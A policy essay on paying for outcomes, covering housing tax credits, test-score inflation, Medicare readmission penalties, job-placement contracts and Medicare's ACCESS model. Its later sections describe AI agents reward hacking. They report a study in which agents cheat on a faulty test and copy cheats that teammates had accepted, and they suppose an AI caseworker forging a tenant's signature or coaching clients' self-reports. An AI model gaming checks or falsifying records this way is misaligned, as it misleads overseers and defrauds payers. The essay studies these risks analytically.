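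The housing credit shows what can happen when investors own part of what they fund. The investor has used up its credits by about the fifteenth year and usually leaves. To keep the homes affordable, federal law allows a non-profit partner to hold a right of first refusal, a right to buy the building before anyone else. The minimum price is roughly the remaining debt plus the taxes due on the sale. If a building is worth $15 million and has $6 million of debt, the non-profit might pay a little over $6 million. An investor who can block the sale can demand a share of the nearly $9 million difference.

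A small group of for-profit investors has been doing this, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2022). Many were not part of the original deals. In 2020 a Florida court described "aggregators" that buy the original investors' stakes and then try to extract money that nobody in the deal had intended them to have, according to the National Housing & Rehabilitation Association's *Year 15-Exit Disputes* (2024). Affordable Housing Finance describes the challengers as a new type of investor.

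The legal dispute is over what triggers the non-profit's right of first refusal. Such a right normally applies only when an owner is ready to accept someone else's offer, so an investor who wants to stay can argue that no such offer exists. A federal court in Washington State ruled in 2019 that non-profits must meet the ordinary state-law requirements for the right, according to Nixon Peabody (2019). In 2022 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted a looser trigger, reasoning that the right would otherwise be meaningless.

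On the investors' side, Sidley (2022), another law firm, argues that the appeals court blurred the line between a right of first refusal, which the tax law protects, and an option to buy at will, which it does not. It adds that the court's view of what investors are owed does not match how the industry writes its deals. Investors can reasonably expect courts to enforce the contracts under which they bought their stakes.

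Even winning a dispute over control of tax-credit housing is expensive for non-profits. By October 2020, dozens of them had spent about five years in costly litigation. Planetizen's *Losing Nonprofit Control of Tax Credit Housing?* (2020) described a victory by one in Opa-locka, Florida. National Housing Trust (2026) still warns that the disputes could let investors take profits from buildings meant for poor tenants. The rules for an outcome credit that paid for clinics or housing would need to settle in advance who owns them when the credits run out.

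### When the state depends on a few companies

If a handful of automated companies paid for most of a country's welfare, the government might find it hard to regulate them. It might also neglect its citizens. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) compare a future state that lives on AI revenue with "rentier states", which earn most of their income from oil instead of from their people's work. They argue, much like the argument Trammell and Ho set out, that such a government has little reason to look after people it does not need. Economists call the poor record of many resource-rich countries the resource curse. Irwin, Wu and Barez conclude that governments should pass a tax on AI use before they lose the incentive to do so.

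The claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are much richer than most countries and spend heavily on their citizens. The main thing those citizens lack is the power to remove their rulers. The comparison with these states therefore supports a narrower fear, that people may receive generous benefits but have little say over them.

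The direction of cause is also uncertain. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them, which suggests that oil money does most harm where institutions are already weak. Voters in a democracy can also punish a government whether or not it needs their taxes. The proposed remedy of taxing early would still make the state depend on AI revenue. Its only benefit is that voters would set the terms while they still have some leverage.

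A government that depends on a few payers can lose their money even if they make no political threats. During the 2008 financial crisis, several of the largest buyers of housing credits lost the profits that made the credits useful, and demand collapsed just as many tenants needed help. In 2009 Congress let states exchange credits for cash from the Treasury at 85 cents on the dollar so that building could continue.

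A levy on AI use would raise steadier revenue than a tax on profits and be harder to escape by moving abroad. Irwin and colleagues propose collecting it where people use the AI, not where the company is based. But they would have cloud-computing companies count the tokens and report the tax due, and some of the largest cloud companies also sell AI models. They would apply the same rules to a company that does both, so it would report the tax due on its own models.

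An outcome credit would also change the balance of power, because companies would pay for the services directly. If a company stopped paying, the treasury would collect its levy in cash and could pay the providers itself, but only if a public department still knew who the providers were, what they cost and which ones were good.

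## How a measure improves while the benefit does not

Suppose nobody in the running example cheats. The 800 tenants exist, their leases are genuine, and a good comparison group shows that many of them would not have homes without the service. The public can still get little for its money if the outcome it counts no longer brings the benefit it once did. For example, a tenant may spend the year in a flat she cannot afford to heat and then lose it in the thirteenth month.

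This hollowing out differs from fraud because every claim is true. It also differs from deadweight, where people benefit but would have done so anyway. The provider may well have caused the hollow outcome, so a randomised trial that measures only the paid outcome will show a success. An evaluator can detect the problem only by measuring something the contract does not pay for.

### Gains that appear on only one test

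Schools offer the clearest evidence, because pupils often sit two tests in the same subject and only one affects anybody's job or funding. If pupils have learned more, both scores should rise. When only the score that affects jobs or funding rises, researchers call the gain score inflation.

Daniel Koretz and colleagues published an early demonstration of this in 1991. When an American school district switched to a new standardised maths test, its third-graders' scores dropped by about half a school year, then recovered within four years. The researchers then gave a sample of pupils the old test, which schools no longer prepared them for, and they scored about half a year below earlier third-graders. Schools had got better at preparing children for the new test and worse at preparing them for the old one, and the children's grasp of maths had probably changed little.

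Texas pupils had to pass a state test to graduate from high school, and the state judged teachers and principals partly on the results. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared this test with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of pupils, with no rewards or penalties for schools. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. A gain of 0.4 would lift a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 66th percentile of the earlier scores, and a gain of 0.14 to about the 56th.

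If the NAEP figures are right, a credit paid per point on the state test would have bought only about a third of the reading improvement it paid for. The state test also showed Black and Hispanic pupils gaining more than white pupils, while NAEP showed almost no difference in gains, so any extra payments for disadvantaged pupils would have gone where the scores were most inflated. Some of the progress was real. Texas's fourth-grade maths scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, well ahead of the national gain.

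Under Chicago's 1996 reform, pupils in three grades had to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to move up, and schools with too few pupils at the national norm risked losing their staff. Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, found that scores then rose sharply compared with earlier trends and with other Midwestern cities. By 2000 they were about 0.3 standard deviations above the predicted level in maths and 0.2 in reading, according to *High Stakes in Chicago*, Jacob's summary of the research in Education Next. But scores on a state test that mattered much less to Chicago's schools showed no comparable jump.

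Pupils improved by about seven percentage points on questions about number concepts and computation, which the Iowa test emphasises, but by only 4.3 on problem-solving questions. They also left fewer answers blank. Schools placed more children in special education, which took many of them out of the results, and held more children back in grades where the policy did not require it. Scores rose more slowly in science and social studies than in maths and reading. Cheating by teachers explained only a very small part of the gains.

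Jacob does not conclude that the gains were worthless. The two tests asked different kinds of questions, Chicago had been catching up on the state test before the reform, and pupils may have stopped trying on a test that no longer mattered. Jacob also argues that a child who has learned to add fractions has gained something, whether or not it shows up on another test. That is a good reply to critics of the schools, but it helps a payer less, because a government that pays for test scores in the hope of higher earnings and lower welfare bills needs the skills to last and be useful elsewhere.

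*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared state tests with NAEP from 2009 to 2024 and found that state scores improved faster, by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Since 2015, excluding the pandemic, state scores have risen by an average of 0.04 every two years, while NAEP scores have fallen by 0.01. The gap disappeared between 2011 and 2013 and reversed during the pandemic. It is less than half the size of the gap in Texas reading, which was about 0.13 every two years. States also test things that NAEP does not, so reardon and colleagues describe the gap but do not treat it as proof of score inflation.

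Rewarding test scores can produce real gains. In a randomised trial in rural Andhra Pradesh, India, published in 2011, Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman found that bonuses for teachers raised maths scores by 0.27 standard deviations in two years. Pupils also did better in science and social studies, which carried no bonus. In Kenya, Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer found that teachers with bonuses held more exam-preparation sessions but were absent just as often, and the pupils' gains faded after the bonuses stopped. The Indian tests included questions that rote drilling would not help pupils answer, which may explain part of the difference.

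### Patients who return but do not count

Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans, cuts payments to hospitals where more patients than expected come back within 30 days of going home. The penalties began in October 2012 for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and can now reach 3% of a hospital's Medicare payments. Readmissions fell soon after Congress created the programme in 2010, and researchers credited it for the fall. Later work attributed much of the fall to the way hospitals recorded their patients.

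Analysts adjust readmission rates for how ill the patients are, roughly as follows:

adjusted rate = average rate × (actual rate ÷ predicted rate)

Suppose all three rates are 20%. If hospitals record more illnesses for the same patients, raising the predicted rate to 21%, the adjusted rate falls to 19%, even though the same number of people came back.

In January 2011, Medicare moved to a claim form with room for 25 diagnoses instead of nine or ten. Two months earlier, 81% of admissions had listed nine or ten. That January, 70% listed eleven or more. In *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, Ody, Msall and colleagues recalculated readmission rates using only the first nine diagnoses on each claim. The extra decline after the programme's announcement shrank by 48%, from 1.04 to 0.54 percentage points a year.

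Hospitals were also keeping more people "under observation". These patients often lie in the same wards, under the same staff, as admitted patients, but Medicare classes them as outpatients. If they return and stay under observation, the return does not count as a readmission. Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, studied almost nine million hospital stays and calculated the change in readmissions both ways, in percentage points:

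| | Penalised conditions | Other conditions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting inpatient stays only | −1.48 | −1.13 | −0.35 |
| Counting observation stays too | −0.66 | −0.76 | +0.10 |

Counting everybody cut the fall by more than half, and the last difference is too small to distinguish from zero. Sabbatini and colleagues had already limited the number of diagnoses they used, so this correction is additional to the one for coding. The remaining fall may also have had other causes. Readmissions fell further at hospitals exempt from the penalties, and they fell by a similar amount in Canada, which had no such programme.

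This can happen without bad intent. The longer claim form was a national billing change, and other Medicare rules discouraged short admissions. But the new label can hurt patients, because Medicare normally pays for a skilled nursing home only after three days as an inpatient, and days under observation do not count.

Some patients may also have gone home when they needed to be admitted. *Assessment of Hospital Readmissions From the Emergency Department* (Hsuan, Carr and colleagues, 2020) examined people who returned to an emergency department after a hospital stay. The programme was associated with 1.2% fewer readmissions among those whose condition usually calls for admission. The effect is small, but hospitals are supposed to save money by avoiding unnecessary readmissions, and these were probably necessary.

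Whether the penalties caused deaths is still disputed. In 2018 Rishi Wadhera and colleagues reported in *JAMA* that deaths after discharge had risen among patients with heart failure and pneumonia. Team member Changyu Shen told Cardiovascular Business that if the policy was the cause, it might have led to 10,000 extra deaths in five years. The review *Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States* lists another study, of 124,287 records, that found higher heart-failure mortality after the penalties began.

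*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, however, found that heart-failure deaths after discharge were already rising before Congress acted, and that neither the announcement nor the penalties changed the trend. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a study of more than six million stays in which hospitals that reduced readmissions more also had a weak tendency to reduce deaths. This is reassuring about hospitals as a whole, but it cannot rule out harm to the few patients who were wrongly sent home. A rise that began before the policy is also weak evidence that the policy caused deaths. The evidence that the programme killed people is much weaker than the evidence that most of its measured success was not real.

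A measure can also worsen without any decline in care. Medicare's readmission penalties depend only on patients in traditional Medicare, and the share of people in private Medicare Advantage plans grew from 19% in 2007 to 54% in 2025. According to *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration*, the private plans attract healthier people, partly in ways that medical records do not capture. A hospital in an area where many people have switched is left with sicker traditional Medicare patients and may be penalised as a result. Medicare's three pay-for-performance programmes for hospitals imposed $956 million in penalties in 2019, according to *Combined impact of Medicare's hospital pay for performance programs*.

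### Homes with an expiry date

The benefit can also end without anyone repaying the credit. According to GAO, buildings funded by the Low-Income Housing Tax Credit must stay affordable for at least 30 years. But the tax penalties for breaking the rules end after 15 years, and around then federal law offers many owners a way out of the affordability requirement, called a qualified contract.

After the fourteenth year, the owner can ask the state housing agency to find a buyer who will keep the rents low. If the agency finds none within a year, the rent limits end, although existing tenants keep their protection for three more years. The law sets the price at the building's debts plus the investors' original money, adjusted for inflation, minus any cash the owners have taken out.

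Suppose investors put $9 million into a building that is worth $15 million and has $6 million of debt. After 15 years of 2.5% inflation, their $9 million becomes about $13 million. Adding the debt gives a price of $19 million, less any cash taken out. A buyer would have to pay up to $4 million more than the building is worth and promise to keep the rents low. Such buyers are rare, so an owner can often escape the rent limits just by asking for one. The investors have already collected $10 million of credits for their $9 million.

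The association of state housing agencies has estimated that more than 100,000 homes have been lost through qualified contracts, out of more than three million that the credit has funded. Many states now make developers give up the right to a qualified contract when they apply for the credit. Later expiries will affect far more homes. In 2018 the National Low Income Housing Coalition and the Public and Affordable Housing Research Corporation estimated that nearly 500,000 would reach the end of all their credit-related limits during the 2020s.

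A 2012 study by the research firm Abt Associates for the federal housing department found that most buildings past year 15 kept similar rents and tenants. One reason is that permitted rents in many places are close to market rents, which is consistent with Soltas's estimate that the discount averages 12%. The rent limit does little for tenants in those places but is worth a great deal in neighbourhoods that have become expensive, where owners also have the most to gain by ending it. The average building can therefore change little while the affordable homes worth most to tenants are lost.

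Whether an outcome credit's benefit lasts depends largely on who has to keep the promise. Housing-credit rules bind the building's owner for decades, but in the running example nobody owes the tenant anything after twelve months. A landlord who accepted a low rent for the year can raise it in month thirteen without affecting the credit.

### Six months in a job

Contracts for employment use even shorter periods. Britain's Work Programme let most people combine several jobs to reach the 26 weeks of work that triggered its main payment. A person who stacked shelves through two Christmas seasons and a summer could meet this requirement. The measure did not record whether the work paid enough to live on or led to a better job.

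David Autor and Susan Houseman used Detroit's welfare-to-work programme to test whether the kind of job people were placed in affected their later earnings. The city assigned people to contractors roughly by rotation, and some contractors relied more than others on temporary-work agencies. Jobs with agencies and jobs with ordinary employers both counted as placements. People placed directly with an employer earned substantially more over nearly two years, while agency placements did not raise later earnings and may have lowered them.

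A 26-week threshold would have excluded the shortest agency jobs. The Work Programme's later four-weekly payments, which were capped, gave contractors a reason to care whether people stayed in work after six months. But such payments only extend the period that counts. They do not distinguish a job with prospects from one without, and help can still stop after the last counted month, as it did at the US training centres.

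### What caseworkers could not claim for

In Kirklees, the outcome contract affected how caseworkers helped people as well as whether those people found work. Some frontline staff told the evaluators that collecting the evidence needed for payment could strain their relationships with clients, and that the set outcomes could conflict with what a person wanted. For instance, someone who has just left a violent partner may want to feel safe before thinking about a job, and her caseworker cannot claim payment for waiting with her.

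These complaints are consistent with the greater freedom that caseworkers gained under the outcome contract. A contract that leaves the method open gives them more choice about how to help but narrows what counts as help. That freedom also cost money, and the renewed contract provided much less. A caseworker with twice as many clients can still collect tenancy agreements, so clients can get less help for a long time before the outcome figures show it.

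Complaints about paperwork were more widespread. Anastasiu and colleagues report that people surveyed about the Life Chances Fund most often named the diversion of time and resources as a drawback of these contracts. Providers reported more drawbacks than the public bodies that paid them. The share of providers who complained of diverted time fell by 17 percentage points by the last survey, perhaps because they had learned the system. Time spent on evidence can still be worthwhile if it shows managers which clients are struggling.

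### Does the money add to other help?

A service can produce every outcome it claims while the total amount of help rises by less, or not at all. Suppose a city spends $8 million a year on homelessness, and companies start funding $8 million of outcomes there. If the council then cuts its own spending by $5 million, homeless people gain only $3 million of services, but the companies still report $8 million on their returns.

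The Life Chances Fund shows how easily the payers' view of new money can mislead. In the last survey, officials at the local bodies that paid for outcomes ranked additional funding first among the contracts' accomplishments, while providers ranked it fourth. Only 31 officials answered. A central government grant is additional money for a council, but it comes from the same taxpayers, and the survey cannot show what the government would otherwise have done with it.

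Research on earmarked money suggests that governments usually use only part of it to replace their own spending. William Evans and Ping Zhang studied American states that reserve their lottery profits for schools. Each extra dollar of profit raised school spending by somewhat more than half a dollar, because states used part of the money to replace what they would have spent anyway. A credit might add less, because a government short of levy revenue would have a reason to cut its own spending and could use the credit money to justify the cut.

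Families also provide help that no budget records. If a credit paid for each frail person still living at home after a year, a provider could earn it for a woman whose daughter had given up work to look after her. The outcome would be genuine, but the daughter would bear most of the burden. Paid services might relieve her instead, and families do not simply stop helping when they get such services. In Channeling, a large US trial of the 1980s, frail older people who received extra paid care at home lost little of the unpaid help they had been getting. But that trial paid for care, whereas a contract that paid only for the result would give providers a reason to look for families already doing the work.

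### Does payment weaken the wish to help?

Some economists argue that paying for good behaviour can reduce it by changing what it means to the person doing it. The Swiss economist Bruno Frey called this the crowding out of motivation. In a 1997 study, Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a local nuclear waste site, and about 51% said yes. When the researchers added an offer of compensation, support fell to about 25%.

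Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested the idea with real money in Israel. When day-care centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, late pickups roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. In another experiment, schoolchildren collected donations for charity from door to door. Unpaid children collected an average of 239 shekels. A 1% commission lowered the average to 154, and a 10% commission brought it only back up to 219.

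These studies concern individuals, modest sums and acts that people had seen as a duty. A provider that can earn $10,000 for each of hundreds of clients faces a different choice, and an organisation has no sense of duty apart from that of its staff. Crowding out can occur only if the payment changes how staff see their work, which is unlikely where they often do not know about the payment, as in the Mental Health and Employment Partnership.

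Field evidence is mixed even where individuals earn the money themselves. Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera and Kelsey Jack recruited hairdressers in Zambia to sell condoms for a public health organisation. Cash commissions neither raised nor lowered sales compared with asking for volunteers, so money did not drive out the wish to help. Recognising the hairdressers with a star displayed in the shop for each batch sold doubled sales.

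The closest evidence about organisations comes from India, where companies that had given voluntarily gave less after the 2% rule. Frey's theory would predict this, but a simpler explanation is that giving no longer set a company apart once everyone was legally expected to give. An outcome credit could reduce a company's charitable giving for either reason. The day-care experiment suggests that ending the credit might not restore that giving.

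## What changes when AI systems deliver and measure the services

The contracts described so far paid people to help others, and many of these contracts aimed to get participants into work. In a highly automated economy, a job may no longer be a good sign that somebody's life has improved, and AI systems may deliver many of the services and check the results.

### When there are fewer jobs to find

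Job retention was the second most common type of paid outcome in the Life Chances Fund, with 18 uses, according to Anastasiu and colleagues. Governments like to pay for jobs because a job usually means that the worker earns a wage and stops claiming benefits, and that an employer has judged the worker's skills worth buying.

A job placement adds to employment only if it does not take the job from someone else. Suppose a town has 1,000 job-seekers and 900 vacancies, some of which stand empty because applicants lack the right skills. A provider that trains 300 clients to fill the empty ones adds to the town's employment. If the town instead has only 300 vacancies and employers fill each one within days, every client the provider places takes a job that another applicant would have got. The provider still earns $3 million for 300 placements at $10,000 each, though no more people are working.

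In a study published in 2013, Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested whether helping some job seekers in France made it harder for others to find work. They randomly varied the share of unemployed young graduates in each area who were offered intensive help with finding work. After eight months, graduates assigned to the help were more likely to have a stable job. The gains soon faded, and they came partly at the expense of graduates who did not get the help, especially where jobs were scarce. If AI greatly reduced the demand for labour, most places would resemble the areas where the programme worked worst.

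### Hiring people for the credit

A company could also earn credits for job outcomes by hiring people itself. Hiring somebody pays whenever the value of that person's work plus the credit exceeds the wage. Suppose the wage is $20,000 a year and the credit is $10,000 for each person who stays for a year:

| Value of the person's work | Company's gain without the credit | Company's gain with the credit |
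|---|---|---|
| $22,000 | $2,000 | $12,000 |
| $12,000 | −$8,000 | $2,000 |
| $5,000 | −$15,000 | −$5,000 |

The company would have hired the $22,000 worker anyway, so the public gets nothing for its money, as mostly happened under the Work Opportunity Tax Credit. The $12,000 worker gets a job that would not otherwise exist and does some useful work. Paying for that job is an ordinary wage subsidy, which can make sense when many people are unemployed.

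The company would not hire the $5,000 worker at this wage, but it could cut the job's hours. The Fair Chance Fund counted 16 hours a week as full-time work. At $12 an hour, a year of 16-hour weeks costs $9,984, so a company could pay somebody to do nothing useful and still gain $16. As machines get better at everything, more workers would fall into this last group, and their jobs would become cash payments with compulsory attendance. Some people might still like the routine and companionship, but the treasury could have given them the money without requiring the hours.

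### Outcomes that would still mean something

Outcomes that people value for their own sake hold up better.

| Outcome | What a verifier could count | What changes if jobs are scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | Months in a settled home | Tenants without wages need help with rent for longer |
| Health | Blood pressure, days in hospital, symptom scores | Very little |
| Learning | Scores on tests that pupils have not practised for | Learning no longer leads as reliably to higher pay |
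| Social ties | Time spent with other people, reported loneliness | More people lose the company of colleagues |

Governments would have to price some of these outcomes differently. DWP prices qualifications by the benefit savings it expects from them, so a qualification that no longer leads to a job would have almost no value under this method. A child who can read is still better off, so officials would have to decide what reading is worth in itself.

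Social ties would be the hardest outcome to verify. Tenancy records and blood tests exist whether or not anyone pays for them, but there is no register of friendships, so a verifier would mostly have to ask people.

### AI as the assessor

One proposal for doing this cheaply is the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries*. The institute, a research organisation, argues that sellers charge by the hour or the subscription because the results customers really want are expensive to measure. It proposes AI systems that would negotiate for groups of customers and pay sellers according to how much good they did. It illustrates the five parts of such a system with car repair:

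1. The assessor asks customers what they want from a repair, then finds out through interviews or performance data whether the garage delivered it.
2. The bundler groups customers with similar needs and matches them with suitable garages.
3. The contract builder sets a floor price and a ceiling price. A confident garage can accept a lower floor in return for a higher ceiling.
4. The central mechanism assigns groups of customers to garages according to their bids, their confidence and their past results.
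5. Working capital, in the form of loans or insurance, supports the garages until the outcome payments arrive.

These are roughly the jobs that Social Finance and its investors did by hand in the Mental Health and Employment Partnership. The institute's main claim is that AI makes the assessor's work cheap. It says outcome contracts are now common only where the benefit is easy to quantify, checking costs little and neither side knows much more than the other, as when an airline pays for hours of working engine time. AI could interview people about less tangible benefits, such as friendship or meaningful work, so similar contracts could spread to those areas.

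AI could make interviews much less expensive. Suppose a human interview costs $50 and an AI interview costs $1. Interviewing the 1,000 people in the running example every month for a year would cost $600,000 with human interviewers, or 7.5% of the $8 million credit, and $12,000 with AI, or 0.15%.

The institute planned to test the idea on 200 people over a summer by matching them with outings, events and venues that might improve their social lives. It would have asked participants how satisfied they were compared with what they would have done by themselves, so even a good result would have depended on their guesses about the alternative. The institute does not seem to have published any results.

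The proposal also differs from an outcome credit in who pays. Customers in the institute's proposal spend their own money, so they have a reason to complain about bad service. The institute worries about garages bribing customers for good reviews, but such a bribe has to make up for a car that still doesn't work. Under an outcome credit, the client pays nothing. A provider that earns $10,000 for each client who reports a better life could offer a client $1,000 to say so, and both would gain.

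### Forged records and coached answers

AI makes it cheaper to help people and cheaper to fake the evidence, and the balance between the two matters. In the earlier model of gaming, the provider divides its effort between real help and tricks that raise the count twice as fast. Suppose AI cuts the cost of the tricks to a fraction *k* of what it was and leaves the cost of real help unchanged. The largest net gain the public can get from the contract is then

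½ ÷ (1 + 4/*k*)

With *k* = 1, the gain is 0.1, as before. If tricks alone cost a quarter as much, it falls to about 0.03, because the payer has to cut the reward almost to nothing. If real help and tricks both cost a quarter as much, the gain rises to 0.4.

Whether AI helps more with delivering a service or with faking it will probably depend on the service. An AI tutor can make real teaching much cheaper, and a supervised exam is still hard to fake. AI does much less to lower the cost of a flat, but it can fake a lease, photographs of a furnished room and a letter from a landlord in seconds.

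A provider can also influence clients' self-reports without forging anything. An AI system that talks to a lonely client every day has many chances to persuade them that their life has improved.

The simplest way for an AI system to inflate questionnaire scores would be to give people an encouraging talk just before they answer. An auditor who can read the transcripts would find that fairly easily, but encouraging remarks spread over a year of conversations would be much harder to pick out.

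People know their own sadness well, so their answers about it may be hard to influence. But therapy is partly meant to change how people see their lives, so it may be impossible to tell from a transcript whether a chatbot was treating a patient or coaching them to give better answers.

Reading transcripts reduces people's privacy. The institute's assessor would collect information about their sources of meaning, their finances and the people close to them, and the institute expects that AI could eventually infer much of this. A garage customer who dislikes that can take the car elsewhere, but a homeless person offered a flat on condition of monthly interviews has much less choice. The friends and relatives discussed in those interviews have not consented. But less monitoring would make forged tenants harder to catch.

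### Medicare's ACCESS model

AI could also remove one reason for neglecting hard cases by making help cheaper. In the running example, at $10,000 per outcome, a provider expects to make more by helping a hard case than by parking it only if the help costs less than $2,500. It currently costs $9,000. If an AI system could give equally good help for $2,000, the provider would expect to make $3,000 by helping and $2,500 by parking.

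Medicare's ten-year ACCESS model, which began on 5 July 2026, is a national test of outcome payments for technology-supported care. It pays organisations to manage patients' long-term conditions in person, by video or through apps and wearable devices. TechTarget's *CMS taps Verily, Noom, 150+ others to participate in ACCESS model* lists Slingshot AI, which makes a therapy chatbot, among the first participants. Most of them had never served Medicare patients. Counsel Health (2026) plans to offer care it calls "AI-native" under the model from early 2027.

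At a launch event in September, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., gave the usual argument for paying for outcomes: "When we pay for activity instead of outcomes, we get more activity." *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume* (Payerchin, 2026) reports that the programme had accepted 160 organisations by then.

The rules are in CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*, published by the agency that runs Medicare. The yearly payment depends on the patient's condition:

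| Condition | Maximum in the first year | What decides success |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure and other early risks | $360 | Blood pressure, weight, cholesterol and blood sugar |
| Diabetes, kidney disease or heart disease | $420 | The same measures |
| Long-term joint or muscle pain | $180 | Patients' answers to questionnaires |
| Depression or anxiety | $180 | Patients' answers to questionnaires |

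Medicare pays up to half of its share in monthly instalments and withholds the rest until the year ends. An organisation can earn the full amount if at least half of its patients meet all their targets. Medicare also cuts the payment if too many patients get similar care elsewhere. Axios' *Medicare's health tech spending test* (2026) reports upfront payments as low as $7.50 per patient per month.

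Some of the rules address failures seen in earlier schemes. Targets depend on where patients start, so somebody whose systolic blood pressure is 160 counts as a success at 145, although the medical goal is below 130. This gives providers less reason to avoid very ill patients. Patients who disappear stay in the calculation and count as failures, so providers can't choose when to stop counting somebody, as American job-training centres did.

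Other rules leave room for gaming. Once half its patients have met their targets, an organisation earns nothing more for helping the rest. It could therefore concentrate on the half most likely to meet their targets and give the others only the minimum contact the rules require. CMS plans to publish each organisation's results, adjusted for how ill its patients are, which gives organisations some reason to help the others too.

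The timing rules for depression and pain are also generous. An organisation may file the final score at any time from 180 days before the end of the year to 60 days after it, and a later relapse does not cancel the success. Suppose a patient's mood fluctuates, and the score has a 30% chance of meeting the target on any given day without treatment. If the organisation can measure the score on three well-separated days and file the best result, the chance rises to about 66%. That would move its success rate from below the threshold for full payment to above it.

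The model also pays for some activity. NCPA's *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026), a pharmacists' association newsletter item, tells members that three contacts a year with a patient could earn them $100. That money comes from a separate payment for clinicians who review a patient's progress, and it is more than the $72 that depends on results for a depressed patient (half of Medicare's 80% share of the $180).

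Most criticism has been about the rates. Omada Health, a large digital-health company, stayed out of the first round. Its president, Wei-Li Shao, told Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model* that the payments do not cover the cost of good care. Omada would gain from higher rates, but its complaint is more believable because it gave up the business. McDermott+'s *Assessing ACCESS* notes that the flat payments do not rise for sicker patients, which could undo some of the benefit of flexible targets. A payment of $180 a year would cover only two hours of clinicians' time per patient at $90 an hour, with nothing left for software or offices.

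In *ACCESS*, NAACOS, an association of medical groups, interprets the low rates as a deliberate push towards technology and warns that direct advertising to patients could leave them with confusing, fragmented care. CMS officials do hope technology will lower costs. Sutton and Shiff (2025), in *Improving ACCESS to Technology-Supported Care with Outcome-Aligned Payments*, expect the payment model to encourage AI tools that find people who might benefit. Similar tools could find the people most likely to meet their targets.

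No outcome data exist yet. Under the rules, the earliest final scores can arrive in January 2027 for depression and pain, and in April for blood pressure and diabetes. CMS has nevertheless announced that four more groups of conditions, including heart failure and drug addiction, will join in spring 2027 (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*).

The evaluation should still be better than most of those described earlier. According to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency may randomly assign a small share of applicants to a control group that continues to receive ordinary Medicare care. Comparing the two groups could show what the model adds, at least on measures in Medicare's records, such as hospital use. But the payments don't depend on that comparison, so organisations will earn money for patients who would have improved anyway.

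### Paying AI agents for each resolved query

Businesses already buy some AI services by result. In 2023 the software company Intercom began charging 99 cents for each query that its customer-service agent, Fin, resolved. Zendesk, a competitor, introduced a charge per resolution in 2024. Salesforce's initial price that year was $2 per conversation, whether or not the customer's problem was solved, which is payment for an output rather than a result.

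It is hard to decide what counts as resolved. Intercom's definition included customers who confirmed that the answer had helped and those who left without asking for anything more. The second group includes people who gave up or phoned the company instead, and buyers have complained about paying for them. Sellers can reasonably reply that satisfied people seldom write back to say so.

Suppose an AI agent handles 1,000 queries. In 200 cases the customer confirms the answer, in 400 the customer leaves without responding, and the other 400 go to human staff. The seller charges $0.99 for each of the 600 cases that didn't go to staff, for a total of $594. If a quarter of the customers who left without responding had given up, only 500 got help, and each real resolution cost $1.19. The seller could raise the bill by making the button for reaching a person harder to find.

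ACCESS does the opposite and counts a missing final score as a failure. That is much safer for welfare contracts, where the people who stop answering are often the ones in most trouble. A looser rule can work in customer-service contracts because the buyer sees the complaints and lost sales and can change supplier. But under an outcome credit with a rate of 1, the company gets its money back whether or not the person was helped, and it may never hear from someone who gave up.

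### When AI agents copy cheating

AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a passing score by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on how it spreads, with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code could not pass every test. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

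Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents who could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, and 4% among those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced copying but did not stop it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw one of these cheats in the team's records also cheated. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record noted that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat.

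The effect differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the task.

The closest equivalent in a welfare contract is a payment rule that an honest provider sometimes cannot meet. Suppose a tenant is still housed but is in hospital and cannot sign the twelve-month form when it is due. An AI caseworker could report the problem or forge the signature. If it can see past claims in a shared file, including forged ones that the verifier accepted, Vaid's results suggest that it may copy the forgeries.

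That step is an inference, because Vaid's agents wrote code rather than handling claims about people, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The cheating also did not always carry over. In networks of 256 agents, all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule. A forged signature is more obviously wrong than code that returns an expected answer, so a model might refuse to forge one.

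The audit result still fits poorly with the rule that a large enough penalty deters fraud, which assumes that cheats weigh the gain against the risk. Vaid's agents were not paid, and most of them copied an approach whose author had been penalised. But penalties can influence the company that chooses and supervises the agents. Its choice of model may matter a great deal, because one model could handle every client of a large provider. Human caseworkers vary more, and at the Corpus Christi job-training centre, caseworkers' concern for the neediest applicants outweighed the incentive.

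### When a model works for its grader

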